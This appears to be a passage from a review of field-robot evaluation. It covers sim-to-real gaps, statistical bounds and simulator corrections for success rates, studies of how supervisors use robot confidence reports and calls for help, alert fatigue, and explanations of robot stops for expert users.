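Driving a robot onto 450 patches of ground is slow, and the worst patches may damage it. A simulator can run thousands of crossings without damaging the robot. Developers train and test robots in simulation, and JPL's engineers use simulations to check Mars drives before sending the commands. The problem is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the real world.

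The gap between simulation and outdoor conditions can lower a robot's success rate and also make its confidence wrong, which is harder to notice than extra failures. In the sandbag test by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, the model-quality score fell much less on the real robot than on the simulated one, so an alarm with a threshold chosen from the simulated runs could have failed to go off on the real rough patch.

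### What simulators get wrong

Loose or slippery ground makes a robot perform worse and makes its confidence estimates wrong. Many simulators treat the ground as rigid, so simulated snow doesn't give way and simulated grass doesn't wrap round a leg. In *QuadVerse*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of friction alone. They recorded a four-legged robot walking over ground that was slippery in places, then replayed its commands in a simulator that used the same friction everywhere. The simulated robot was 0.70 m from the real robot's position on average. A robot that based its forecasts on this simulator would therefore mispredict its own position.

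Plants can cause the opposite error. If a simulator treats leaves as solid, a robot may underestimate its chances of success and learn to avoid foliage it could push through. *Agri-Sim* (2026), a simulator for greenhouse robots, reproduces the look and shape of crops but not how they bend. *Find the Fruit* (2025) simulated bending plants for a robot that moves foliage aside to uncover fruit. The robot succeeded in 96.1% of simulated attempts and up to 86.7% of attempts on real plants. The simulated plants were abstract, so a robot can evidently learn this skill without exact copies of real plants.

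Changes in light mainly lower the performance of robots that rely on cameras. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026), a wheeled robot that follows instructions scored about 19% lower in reality than in simulation on a measure combining success with path length, even after extra training on real data. The paper attributes the drop to sensor noise, lighting and changes in the surroundings. Poor light may also affect confidence, though the confidence scores that Gaus and colleagues tested ranked errors about as well with half the frames missing as with all of them present.

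Dust and rain can probably both hide real obstacles and show up as obstacles in lidar data. Developers often simulate bad measurements by adding random errors. Roth, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation*, added noise to their simulated height maps and deleted patches of them. This is useful preparation, but random errors may not reproduce the effect of mud on a lens, which can hide the same part of the view for an hour.

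The effect of a sensor fault depends on whether the robot can detect it. A dead camera lowers performance, but software can easily detect that the images have stopped. A working sensor that misses an object is worse because the path looks clear. *FlowRow* (2026) describes an orchard robot, trained only in simulation, whose depth camera didn't reliably pick up a thin signpost near the entrance to a row, and a person had to step in briefly.

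Lost positioning is easy to overlook in simulation because the simulator always has the robot's true position. *FlowRow* delayed the robot's position readings by one or two seconds in simulated tests, and the robot handled this better than the reference planner. Gradual drift is more dangerous than a short delay, because a robot that doesn't detect the drift is off course and overconfident. A robot that tracks its uncertainty, as Perseverance does, loses only performance when it stops early.

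Losing communication doesn't make a robot more likely to get stuck, so its confidence that it can cross a stretch of ground can remain correct. But its calls for help may go unanswered, and failures may take longer to fix. A simulation in which the supervisor always answers immediately will overestimate how well the robot and supervisor work together. If the task includes reporting back, as it does underground, the robot's confidence in completing it will also be too high.

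### Randomising and rebuilding the simulated world

A common remedy is to randomise the simulator, varying features such as friction, colour and lighting so widely that real conditions should fall within the range. Tommaselli and colleagues trained the crop robot TerraSentia among rows of plain cylinders in random colours, and it then crossed real gaps in corn. A crude simulator can therefore teach a useful skill, but a robot's success rate there is weak evidence of how well it will perform among real plants.

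Randomisation covers only what the designers thought to vary. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a small robot trained in simulation was given ten real-world trials and reached its goal in 60% of those indoors and 40% of those outdoors. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle it hadn't met in training, such as a small square curb. Randomisation can also distort the robot's confidence. If designers make a tenth of the simulated ground slippery, the robot learns to expect that proportion, whatever the real proportion is.

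Developers can recreate the actual site in simulation. Chen and colleagues made a three-dimensional model from video and had a language model estimate the friction of each type of ground, which reduced the average error in replaying the real robot's path from 0.70 m to 0.20 m. They then tried different friction values on the slippery parts and kept those that best reproduced the path, which reduced the error to 0.12 m.

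This recalibration requires someone to drive the robot at the site first. Chen and colleagues adjusted only friction, on mostly rigid ground, so their method wouldn't capture wheels or feet sinking into mud. A friction value measured on a dry day may also be wrong after rain. Training in reconstructions of a few sites doesn't prepare a robot for every other site either. The robot in *ReaDy-Go* (2026) trained in reconstructions of three real places, and its success rate in a fourth was just over 50%.

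### Blind-Wayfarer in a simulated forest and a real one

A robot can also avoid relying on things that are hard to simulate. Xu, Zauner and Tarapore (2025), in *Blind-Wayfarer*, designed a method for escaping from dense woodland without lidar, a map or satellite positioning. The robot needs a compass, a tilt sensor and some way to tell that it has stopped moving. It works as follows:

1. The robot drives in a chosen compass direction until it hits something, tilts too far or gets stuck.
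2. It reverses, turns 30° clockwise and adds the turn to a running total.
3. It then curves anticlockwise, feeling for the edge of the obstacle, and subtracts the angle it turns. If it is blocked again, it repeats step 2.
4. When the total returns to zero, it resumes its original direction.

The running total stops the robot from circling inside a U-shaped barrier. Without it, a robot that turned back towards its goal after every collision could keep hitting the same barrier forever.

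Xu and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional forest simulator containing trees, fallen branches and places where the wheels slipped or stuck. It succeeded in 99.7% of 1,000 runs. Two real rovers of different sizes then used it to escape in all 20 trials in a wood in Southampton, England. A method that chose random directions freed the larger rover from a maze of branches in only one of ten trials. The random method had also done worse in simulation, so the ranking of the two methods was the same in the simulator and outdoors.

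The simulated and real success rates measure different things. A simulated run counted as a failure if the robot didn't reach the finish within 90 seconds. In the real woodland, the larger rover took 133 seconds on average at one site and 152 at the other. The simulated and real courses were different, but under a 90-second limit most of the larger rover's successes would have counted as failures.

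The real rovers also sometimes climbed onto branches and flipped over or lost their grip, and a person had to put them back near the same spot, facing the same way. Xu and colleagues report an average of 11 interventions for the larger rover and 6 for the smaller one, but it isn't clear whether these are per trial. The two-dimensional simulator left out this problem because it can't show a robot climbing onto a branch. The real trials show that the escape method works when someone is there to right the rover, but not that the rover could escape alone at night.

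### What 20 successes in 20 trials show

Even without the interventions, 20 successes wouldn't confirm a failure rate near the simulated 0.3%. The 95% bound used earlier is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of 20 successes in a row, (1 − *p*)²⁰, falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

The true failure rate could therefore still be more than 40 times the simulated one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same figure and approximates the bound as 3/*n* for larger numbers of trials. The bound falls slowly. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 error-free trials to get it below 10% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

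The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Xu and colleagues ran theirs at two sites in one wood, and repeated runs at the same site may succeed or fail for the same reason. If the site alone decided the outcome, the 20 trials would give no more information than two, and the bound would rise to 78%. The correct bound is probably between the formula's figure and 78%, but one run in each of ten more woods would give more information than ten more runs at the same two sites.

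Three cases with both simulated and real results show how little a small trial can settle:

| Task | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving foliage to find fruit | 96.1% | Up to 86.7% |
| Walking to an outdoor goal (Chen and colleagues) | 92% of 200 runs | 84% of 25 trials |
| Escaping from woodland (Xu and colleagues) | 99.7% of 1,000 runs | 100% of 20 trials, with help |

The drop of 8 percentage points in the second row is uncertain because it comes from only 25 trials. The 21 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%, so the real gap from the simulated 92% could be much larger than 8 points, or there could be none. Researchers need about 356 trials of each robot to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 70%, according to *Physical AI*.

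Many field results rest on even fewer trials. The orchard robot in *FlowRow* completed all three runs along a row but only three of five crossings between rows without help. *GemNav* (2026), whose navigation system learned from real recordings, reports seven successes in seven trials with one legged robot on natural terrain, counting only "uninterrupted" trials. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%.

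A simulated success rate can depend heavily on the course, and extra runs on the same course make it more precise without predicting how the robot will do on a different one. In *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated robot succeeded every time in straight rows but did worse as the rows became more curved. In *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation* (2025), a navigation policy trained for farmland averaged only a 46.69% success rate on simulated lunar ground.

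### Confidence learned from simulated falls

Simulation is especially useful for teaching a robot about failure, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times. Roth and colleagues used it to train a forward dynamics model. Given a height map, the robot's recent motion and a possible series of movements, the model predicts the robot's position over the next five seconds and the probability of failure. A planner compares 2,048 such series and favours those that lead towards the goal at low risk.

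After training in simulation, the model also learned from recordings of a person safely driving a real four-legged robot over pavement, through snow and in a forest. On new recordings from similar places, this extra training reduced the average error in predicted position by 34% in the forest, 31% in snow and 30% on pavement. The gain on pavement suggests that soft ground wasn't the only cause of the gap between simulation and reality. Roth and colleagues attribute this gain to abrupt movements in the pavement recordings.

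This is good evidence that real data can correct a model's predictions of movement, but the recordings contain no collisions, because a collision could have damaged the robot. The model's failure probabilities still come from simulation, so a supervisor can't tell whether a reported 5% risk means that about one real attempt in twenty would fail.

The model caught about 87% of failures in simulated terrain with obstacles but only about 10% on simulated flat ground, where failures were rare. Roth and colleagues suspect that the flat-ground failures were simulator glitches, so a robot may also learn to expect failures that don't happen in the real world. The planner reached its goal in 88% of runs among simple simulated obstacles and 74% on terrain with stairs and ramps. The real robot followed a long route in a demonstration, but Roth and colleagues give no real-world success rate.

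To check the failure probabilities, developers would have to let a real robot fail, preferably a cheap or well-padded one moving slowly. They would have to do the same to check a robot that learns in simulation when to ask for help.

### Correcting a simulation with paired trials

If testers run the robot at the same places in both simulation and reality, they can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

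estimated real success = average of the large simulation + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated crossings. Testers then choose another 40 places at random and run the robot at each one, both in simulation and in reality. It succeeds at 95% of them in simulation and 80% in reality. The estimated real-world success rate is 95% + (80% − 95%) = 80%.

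The real trials alone would have given the same answer, because the 40 places were exactly as easy in simulation as the other 1,000. If the testers had happened to pick harder places, where the robot succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality, the estimate would have been 95% + (80% − 90%) = 85%. Subtracting 10 points corrects for the simulator's overestimate, and the result is still above 80% because the chosen places were harder than average in the large simulation.

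Whether this improves the estimate depends on its variance, which measures how much the answer would change if the testers repeated the whole experiment with new places:

variance = Var(simulated)/1,000 + Var(real − simulated)/40.

The first part is 0.95 × 0.05/1,000, or about 0.00005, which is small enough to ignore. The second part depends on whether the same places cause trouble in both worlds. Among the 40 pairs, two simulated runs and eight real ones fail:

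| Simulated failures that also fail in reality | Correlation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.46 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
| One | 0.17 | 0.0045 | 6.7 points |
| Neither | −0.11 | 0.0057 | 7.6 points |
| (Real trials alone) | – | 0.0040 | 6.3 points |

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the estimate's error. The correction improves on the real trials only in the top row, where the 40 pairs are worth about 49 ordinary real trials. In the other two cases the simulator adds more noise than information. The reason is that

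Var(real − simulated) = Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting the simulated results adds their variance to the estimate, so the covariance has to be large enough to outweigh it. In this example, that requires a correlation above about 0.28.

A simulator in which the robot almost always succeeds is a poor choice for this method. With so few simulated failures, the correlation in the example can't exceed 0.46, and Blind-Wayfarer's simulator, with three failures in 1,000 runs, would be even less useful. Testers could get more information from each run by recording a graded result, such as the time taken to escape.

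### How much the correction saves

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm picking up objects, using 60 pairs of real and simulated graded scores. When the correlation between the real and simulated scores was 0.72, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. At 0.59 it needed over 20% fewer, and at about −0.05 it saved none. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. Testers with 40 pairs can therefore judge only roughly how good their simulator is.

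Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight that shrinks when the correlation is weak. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the best possible variance is

(Var(real)/*n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)).

In theory, a useless simulator does no harm because its weight falls to zero. For real car journeys reconstructed in the simulator from recordings, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, and the method cut the variance by up to 83%. For a real four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. The four-legged robot is probably the better guide to field robots, whose contact with the ground is hard to simulate.

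In practice, testers have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting margin of error may be too narrow. In their test, the margin contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs. Their method avoids this problem because its margins are valid for any number of trials.

The main obstacle outdoors is making the pairs, because testers would have to recreate each log, rut and patch of mud in the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same correction to test robots on fine manipulation, rebuilds real scenes from images, but images don't show how soft the ground is.

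In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for pairs. They train a network to predict the outcome from a description or picture of the starting situation, using simulated runs, older tests and some of the new real tests. They apply it to many situations from the place where the robot will work, then correct the average prediction using real trials that the network didn't learn from. In driving tests, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. A grower might photograph 200 gateways and have the robot drive through only 40. The grower would have to choose those 40 at random, because choosing the driest ones would make the correction misleading.

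These methods estimate how well one robot does on average. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that they don't cover comparisons between two robots, and that tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. An average can also hide a dangerous kind of ground, so testers would need separate pairs for mud, snow and long grass.

The correction works for any score on a fixed scale, so testers could also use it to check the robot's confidence. At each paired place, they would record the robot's forecast and the outcome, both in simulation and outdoors, then calculate the Brier scores. If the simulated runs averaged 0.05 and the outdoor scores averaged 0.10 higher than the simulated scores across the pairs, the corrected score would be 0.15. The robot's forecasts would be much less accurate outdoors than in simulation, even if its success rate had hardly changed.

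## Whether supervisors make better decisions with the robot's signals

A forecast helps only if it is accurate and the supervisor uses it, and following an inaccurate one does harm. Brier scores don't show how people respond to forecasts, so researchers need trials to compare supervisors' decisions with and without the robot's signals. Results so far are mixed. Confidence reports have helped people who had little other information, but made no overall difference to people who could check the software's advice themselves. Calls for help have improved results outdoors, though mainly among novices.

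### Sending out a delivery truck

*Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, by McGinley and Ahmed, reports the largest trial, which used the doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. The 255 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each looked at 30 proposed deliveries and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. Some saw a report on the likely outcome, some saw one on the quality of the truck's planner, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. A completed delivery earned 1 point, a capture lost 1 and a cancellation lost 0.25.

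McGinley and Ahmed write that the reports had a strong effect on the score, a weaker effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues add that people who received both reports completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups. Neither account gives figures for these effects, so they are hard to compare with later results. Israelsen and colleagues see the small rise in trust as a good sign, because the task was difficult and the truck often failed. A large rise would have suggested that the reports reassured people whatever they contained.

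The scoring made the decision much easier than most in the field. If *s* is the chance of a successful delivery, sending the truck earns *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1 points on average, and cancelling earns −0.25. People should therefore have cancelled only when *s* was below 37.5%, which means a risk of capture above 62.5%. To do well, they mainly had to recognise the worst jobs, whereas the supervisor of the cornfield robot has to recognise risks of only a few per cent.

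### Accurate reports and random ones

Any message from a robot might make people more careful, whatever its content, so *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) included a robot that chose its reports at random. In the study, 155 people on Mechanical Turk guided a simulated robot across a grid. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and places it had already explored. Craters ended the task, and patches of debris threw the robot off course if it was driving itself. People could switch between steering and letting the robot drive, or abort the task.

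Everyone did some tasks without reports. In the other tasks, the robot first stated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this rating on 100 simulated runs of the task for one group and picked it at random for the other.

Fewer tasks ended in failure with the simulation-based reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues give the effect size as a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but their published test statistic and number of tasks give about 0.15. Both values are modest and smaller than the effect of having a robot that drove well (0.35). The test also treats the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-value suggests.

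People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, which may explain part of the drop in failures. They lost 3 points for an abort and 5 for a failure, so aborting saved points only if the task was likely to fail.

People did more of the steering themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a better one, and tended to do so whether the reports were accurate or random. They had only a few tasks, so they had little chance to learn whether their robot's reports were accurate. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust, so the trial doesn't show how much better accurate reports are than random ones. It does suggest that a supervisor would often let an overconfident robot continue.

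The robot's driving changed how much people trusted it by at least one standard deviation on both trust scales, but its reports didn't change trust significantly. People apparently judged the robot by what they saw it do, even while they used its reports to decide when to take over.

As with the truck, only a large risk of failure changed which choice was better. Each manual move lost 0.1 points, so steering the robot for 30 moves, roughly the length of the grid, lost 3 points. Even if a person never drove into a crater, letting the robot drive was better unless its risk of failure was above 60%.

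### Two further studies

The 2025 article by Israelsen and colleagues in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* contains no human trial, but it cites two more that it describes as having similar findings. One is *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the hardware study with the sandbags and the cardboard box. The only supervisor in that study was its first author, so it can't show whether reports improve other people's decisions. The hardware paper calls for full studies with human participants.

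The other is *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022). *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* cites it as showing better decisions and performance, but *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that novices ignored the robot's confidence levels, with poor results for trust and performance. Both descriptions could be right if the average improvement came mostly from more skilled people. Together with the random-report trial, this suggests that inexperienced supervisors can follow a wrong report or ignore a correct one.

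### Confidence information that made no overall difference

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right.

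The confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use it. They agreed with the software much more readily when its stated confidence was high (a partial eta squared of 0.47, where 0.14 counts as large). When its stated confidence was only moderate, they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, so they were no better at telling the two apart. They also took longer and found the work harder.

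The percentages help to explain this. Advice that is 60% likely to be right is still better than the alternative, so someone with no other information should accept every recommendation. They would be right 75% of the time with or without the confidence labels. The labels could help only by showing the students when to check the advice more carefully, and their extra effort evidently didn't make those checks accurate enough. (Showing them how the software had reached its advice did help.)

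In an earlier trial with pilots (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time and high-confidence advice 89% of the time. If the two were equally common and there were only two options, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who reversed only the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. The pilots were less likely to accept bad advice when they had the confidence information, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct.

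A field robot's confidence report can change the best decision only if some of its values are above the break-even threshold and others are below it.

The students also had no other task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, had helped in experiments where people had a second task. Confidence information may be more useful to people with little time to check for themselves, as is common when supervising a field robot.

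### Novices and experts with a tunnel robot

The person who answers a robot's call for help may not know what to do. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, published in January 2026, 27 research staff and PhD students supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Each tunnel contained a place where the robot would get stuck or choose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

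Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, usually when the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle. More experienced people gave the robot longer to recover by itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

The novices' waypoints were also less useful. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. Overall, the robot covered significantly more ground with help from intermediate or experienced people than alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions left the robot worse off. In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help, because few people noticed the one late wrong turn they needed to correct.

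The people who rated their confidence in their own interventions gave these averages out of 10:

| Experience | People who answered | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 7 | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | 6.8 |

The novices were as confident as the experienced participants, so a robot could not have used these ratings to choose a good helper. But the groups were very small, and five experienced participants are too few to represent experts in general. Participants could intervene only once, which may also have made the novices look worse than they would at work, where they could correct a bad waypoint. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to decide when to step in.

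### The break-even rule when help may fail

The original rule, to call when the risk *p* times the cost of failure *F* exceeds the cost of a call *H*, assumed that help always works. Suppose instead that help prevents a failure with probability *q*. Asking then costs *H* + *p*(1 − *q*)*F* on average, and acting alone still costs *pF*. The robot should ask when

*p* × *q* × *F* > *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*qF*).

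With *H* at 5 minutes, *F* at 120 and *q* at one half, the threshold is 5/60, or about 8.3%, twice the original 4.2%. The table also gives the expected loss from asking when the risk is 6%. The expected loss from acting alone at that risk is 7.2 minutes.

| Chance that help prevents a failure | Ask when the risk is above | Expected loss from asking at 6% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2% | 5.0 min |
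| 80% | 5.2% | 6.4 min |
| 50% | 8.3% | 8.6 min |
| 25% | 16.7% | 10.4 min |

If the risk of failure is 6%, the robot should therefore call a supervisor who prevents 80% of failures but not one who prevents only half. If the only supervisor available would prevent less than about 4% of failures, the robot should never call, however high the risk, unless stopping is itself safer than going on.

Some of the novices' interventions did harm, which the rule can also include. Let *h* be the chance that help causes a failure in a case where the robot would have succeeded alone. The robot should then ask when

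*p* × *q* × *F* > *H* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *F*.

If *q* is one half, an *h* of 5% raises the threshold from 8.3% to 16.7%. This small chance of harm matters because, even at a risk of 10%, the robot would have completed nine in ten of the crossings it calls about without help.

### Learning when to ask

In November 2026, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, published a method that takes both sides into account. It learns whether the robot is likely to make progress alone and whether help is likely to work, much like *p* and *q* in the rule. It works as follows:

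1. The software keeps a short history of the robot's movement, the ground it has explored, the obstacles around it and the time since its last alert.
2. A neural network predicts two scores from this history. One is how much progress the robot will make alone, and the other is how much will follow if a person helps. The network learned both from logs of how much new ground the robot had covered with and without help.
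3. The same network estimates the long-term value of asking and of continuing, and the robot chooses the higher. It doesn't put the two scores from step 2 into a formula. Learning to predict them helps the network to recognise which features of a situation matter.

The network learned from recorded missions through reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good results. Exploring new ground earned 1 point. An alert earned between 6 and 11 points if a person intervened and the robot then made progress. It lost 1 point if the intervention brought no progress, or if nobody answered and the robot managed without help. The scoring had no separate penalty for using the supervisor's time, so designers would have to add one if the supervisor had more urgent work.

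These rewards could also give a person credit for progress that the robot would have made anyway. To check, Jiang and colleagues replayed each of 40 simulated situations once with help and once without. Help led to 7.7 m² more exploration on average (95% confidence interval: 6.5 to 9.0 m²).

For the main simulated test, they built software that imitated the interventions of the 27 people from the tunnel study, in one version for novices and one for experts. They compared the learned method with a fixed rule, which sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10. Another comparison used the two predicted scores directly and asked for help when expected progress alone was below 0.2 and the expected benefit of help was above 0.2. The results are averages over 50 runs with each kind of simulated helper:

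| Method | Area explored, expert / novice help | Recovery time after an alert, expert / novice help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 / 190 m² | 71 / 101 s |
| Two scores with fixed cut-offs | 219 / 205 m² | 44 / 64 s |
| Learned, without predicting the scores | 220 / 199 m² | 40 / 46 s |
| Full learned method | 232 / 217 m² | 29 / 41 s |

The full method did better with novice help than the fixed rule did with expert help, so good timing can make up for some lack of skill. But most of the gain with novices came from predicting the robot's own progress. A version that predicted only this explored 216 m², and adding the prediction about help added only 1 m². The prediction about help did improve timing, since progress in the ten seconds after an alert rose from 8.1 to 12.0 m².

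### Twenty people and a robot outdoors

Jiang and colleagues then tested the method outdoors with a four-legged Spot robot and 20 people, most of them novices. Each person supervised three ten-minute explorations in random order, one with no alerts, one with the fixed rule, and one with the learned method. They also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

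| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned method, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule and 19% more than without alerts. Both differences were significant, and the learned method also led to significantly lower workload than either other condition. The effect sizes (Kendall's W) were 0.47 for area and 0.53 for workload, where 1 means that every participant's results ranked the three conditions in the same order. Differences in trust were not significant, and participants found the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Several said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures.

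This is the best evidence here that a robot's signals can improve supervision outdoors. The researchers didn't test the simpler learned versions outdoors, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. The trial also measured exploration, and many of the problems were dead ends, narrow passages or repeated routes. Noticing one of these a minute late wastes only that minute, but a robot climbing a steep bank could tip over before anyone notices a problem. The results therefore don't show that the method would prevent damage.

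### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts, or too many pointless ones, can become slower to respond or start to ignore them. Jiang and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this alert fatigue. The fixed rule produced 17 alerts per session, about nine of which didn't lead to help and progress. The learned method reduced the total to 10.7 and the unhelpful alerts to about four, but it also produced roughly one fewer useful alert.

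Even so, 10.7 alerts in ten minutes is about 64 an hour from a single robot, or about ten times the rate recommended for chemical-plant operators. An eight-hour shift at this rate would bring more than 500 alerts, although a robot on an ordinary farm should need help less often because the test course was difficult. Three ten-minute sessions are too short to show whether people would still answer alerts promptly late in a shift.

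Fatigue also raises the break-even threshold for calling. If a supervisor who could prevent 80% of failures misses half the calls, they prevent only 40% of failures, and the threshold doubles from 5.2% to 10.4%, assuming each call still takes 5 minutes. A robot that keeps using the old threshold spends more time waiting for answers that don't come. It should make fewer minor calls, but it also needs a safe fallback for when serious ones go unanswered.

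### A trial with working experts

The evidence that a robot's signals improve decisions is strongest for novices who are busy with another task. A well-timed call probably helps them more than a continuous confidence display, because it tells them when to look at the robot. Confidence reports made before a job can help people who must approve or cancel it with little other information, if the reports are accurate and the differences in risk are large. People with the time and information to check each case may gain little from a confidence score.

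There is very little evidence on whether the robot's signals help experts make better decisions. The five experienced people in the tunnel study helped the robot effectively without any confidence reports. The simulated experts did better with the learned calls than with the fixed rule, but they responded instantly and never had other work. A farmer might rightly ignore a warning about a track they know is firm, but might also dismiss a correct warning because the ground looks familiar.

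The field still lacks a trial in which farmers, rover operators and other working experts supervise robots on jobs they know, for whole shifts and alongside their usual work. It should compare no signals, alerts triggered by a simple rule, calls for help that the robot has learned when to make, and calls with a numerical risk estimate. The researchers should record which calls people answer, what they do and whether it helps, along with needless stops and failures without warning.

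Such a trial would have to be large, because competent robots rarely fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 jobs in each of the two conditions, even if every job were independent. They could start more cheaply by showing experts recordings of real jobs, stopping each one at the decision point and asking whether the robot should continue. They could also include deliberately wrong confidence reports, without endangering a robot, to see whether the experts notice.

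## Explaining decisions to expert users

If a robot stops and reports a 7% collision risk, the farmer still doesn't know whether to wipe a sensor, send the robot on or leave it until morning. Trials of numerical confidence reports have had mixed results, perhaps partly because a percentage leaves out the cause. Students in one of those trials benefited from seeing how the software had reached its advice. Expert users could gain more than students from being told the cause because they can compare it with what they know about the machine or the crop, although this helps only if the stated cause is the real one.

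### Four explanations for one stop

Suppose a crop robot stops 40 m into a row of corn. Plants are missing on the left, and a leaf hangs over part of the lidar. The operator could receive any of these explanations:

1. What the robot sensed: plants are missing on the left for the next 2 m, and something covers a third of the lidar's view. The position of the row's left edge is uncertain by 30 cm.
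2. What stopped it: the estimated risk of a collision is 7%, and the limit for driving alone is 4%.
3. Why it didn't take the alternative: at half speed the risk would still be 5%. Reversing out would carry a risk of only 1%, but it would leave 60 m of the row unmeasured.
4. What would let it continue: with a clear lidar, the uncertainty would fall to 10 cm and the risk to 3%.

Each explanation supports a different decision, depending on who reads it:

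| Explanation | Operator | Agronomist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sensed | Does the robot need a visit? | Do the missing plants need a visit? | Is the lidar in a bad position? |
| What stopped it | Should this crossing be an exception? | Is 4% right for plants of this value? | Is the 7% estimate accurate? |
| Why not the alternative | Should it reverse and start the next row? | Would a part-measured row spoil the survey? | Did the planner consider enough options? |
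| What would let it continue | What should I clear or move? | Would the job go better after the leaves die back? | Would a second sensor prevent many stops? |

An operator supervising nine other robots probably wants the fourth explanation first, because it includes an action they can take. The agronomist may care much less about the robot than about the gap, which could come from a pest or a blocked seed drill.

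### How software produces an explanation

The most direct way to explain a robot's decision to stop is with a trace. The software records its measurements, the limits it applied and the comparison that triggered the stop, and a template turns these into a sentence. This works well for an explicit rule such as a tilt limit. If a neural network produced a value that exceeded the limit, the trace shows the value and the limit but not why the value was so high.

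For the third explanation, the planner scores the robot's choice and the alternative, and the software reports the difference. The farmer using the weeding robot ARWAC could challenge a plan this way. The comparison accurately describes how the planner made its choice, but the planner's model of the field may be wrong.

The software generates the fourth explanation by rerunning the decision with one input changed at a time and searching for the smallest change that reverses it. Designers have to limit the search to changes that somebody can make. For example, making the row 12 cm wider might reverse the decision, but nobody can do that until the next planting.

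To explain how a neural network judged a camera image, developers often highlight the regions that influenced it. One common method, Grad-CAM, estimates how strongly the network's answer depends on each visual feature, then colours the parts of the image where the important ones appear. If the colour covers a gap in a crop row, an engineer knows that the network responded to the right place, but not whether it responded to the missing plants or to the bright soil in the gap. Such pictures can help with debugging. *Explainable and data-efficient learning for visual guidance of autonomous agri-robots* (2021), a doctoral thesis, began with a network that steered a crop robot directly from images. The network looked promising but was hard to debug, which led to a new visualisation method and a more transparent network.

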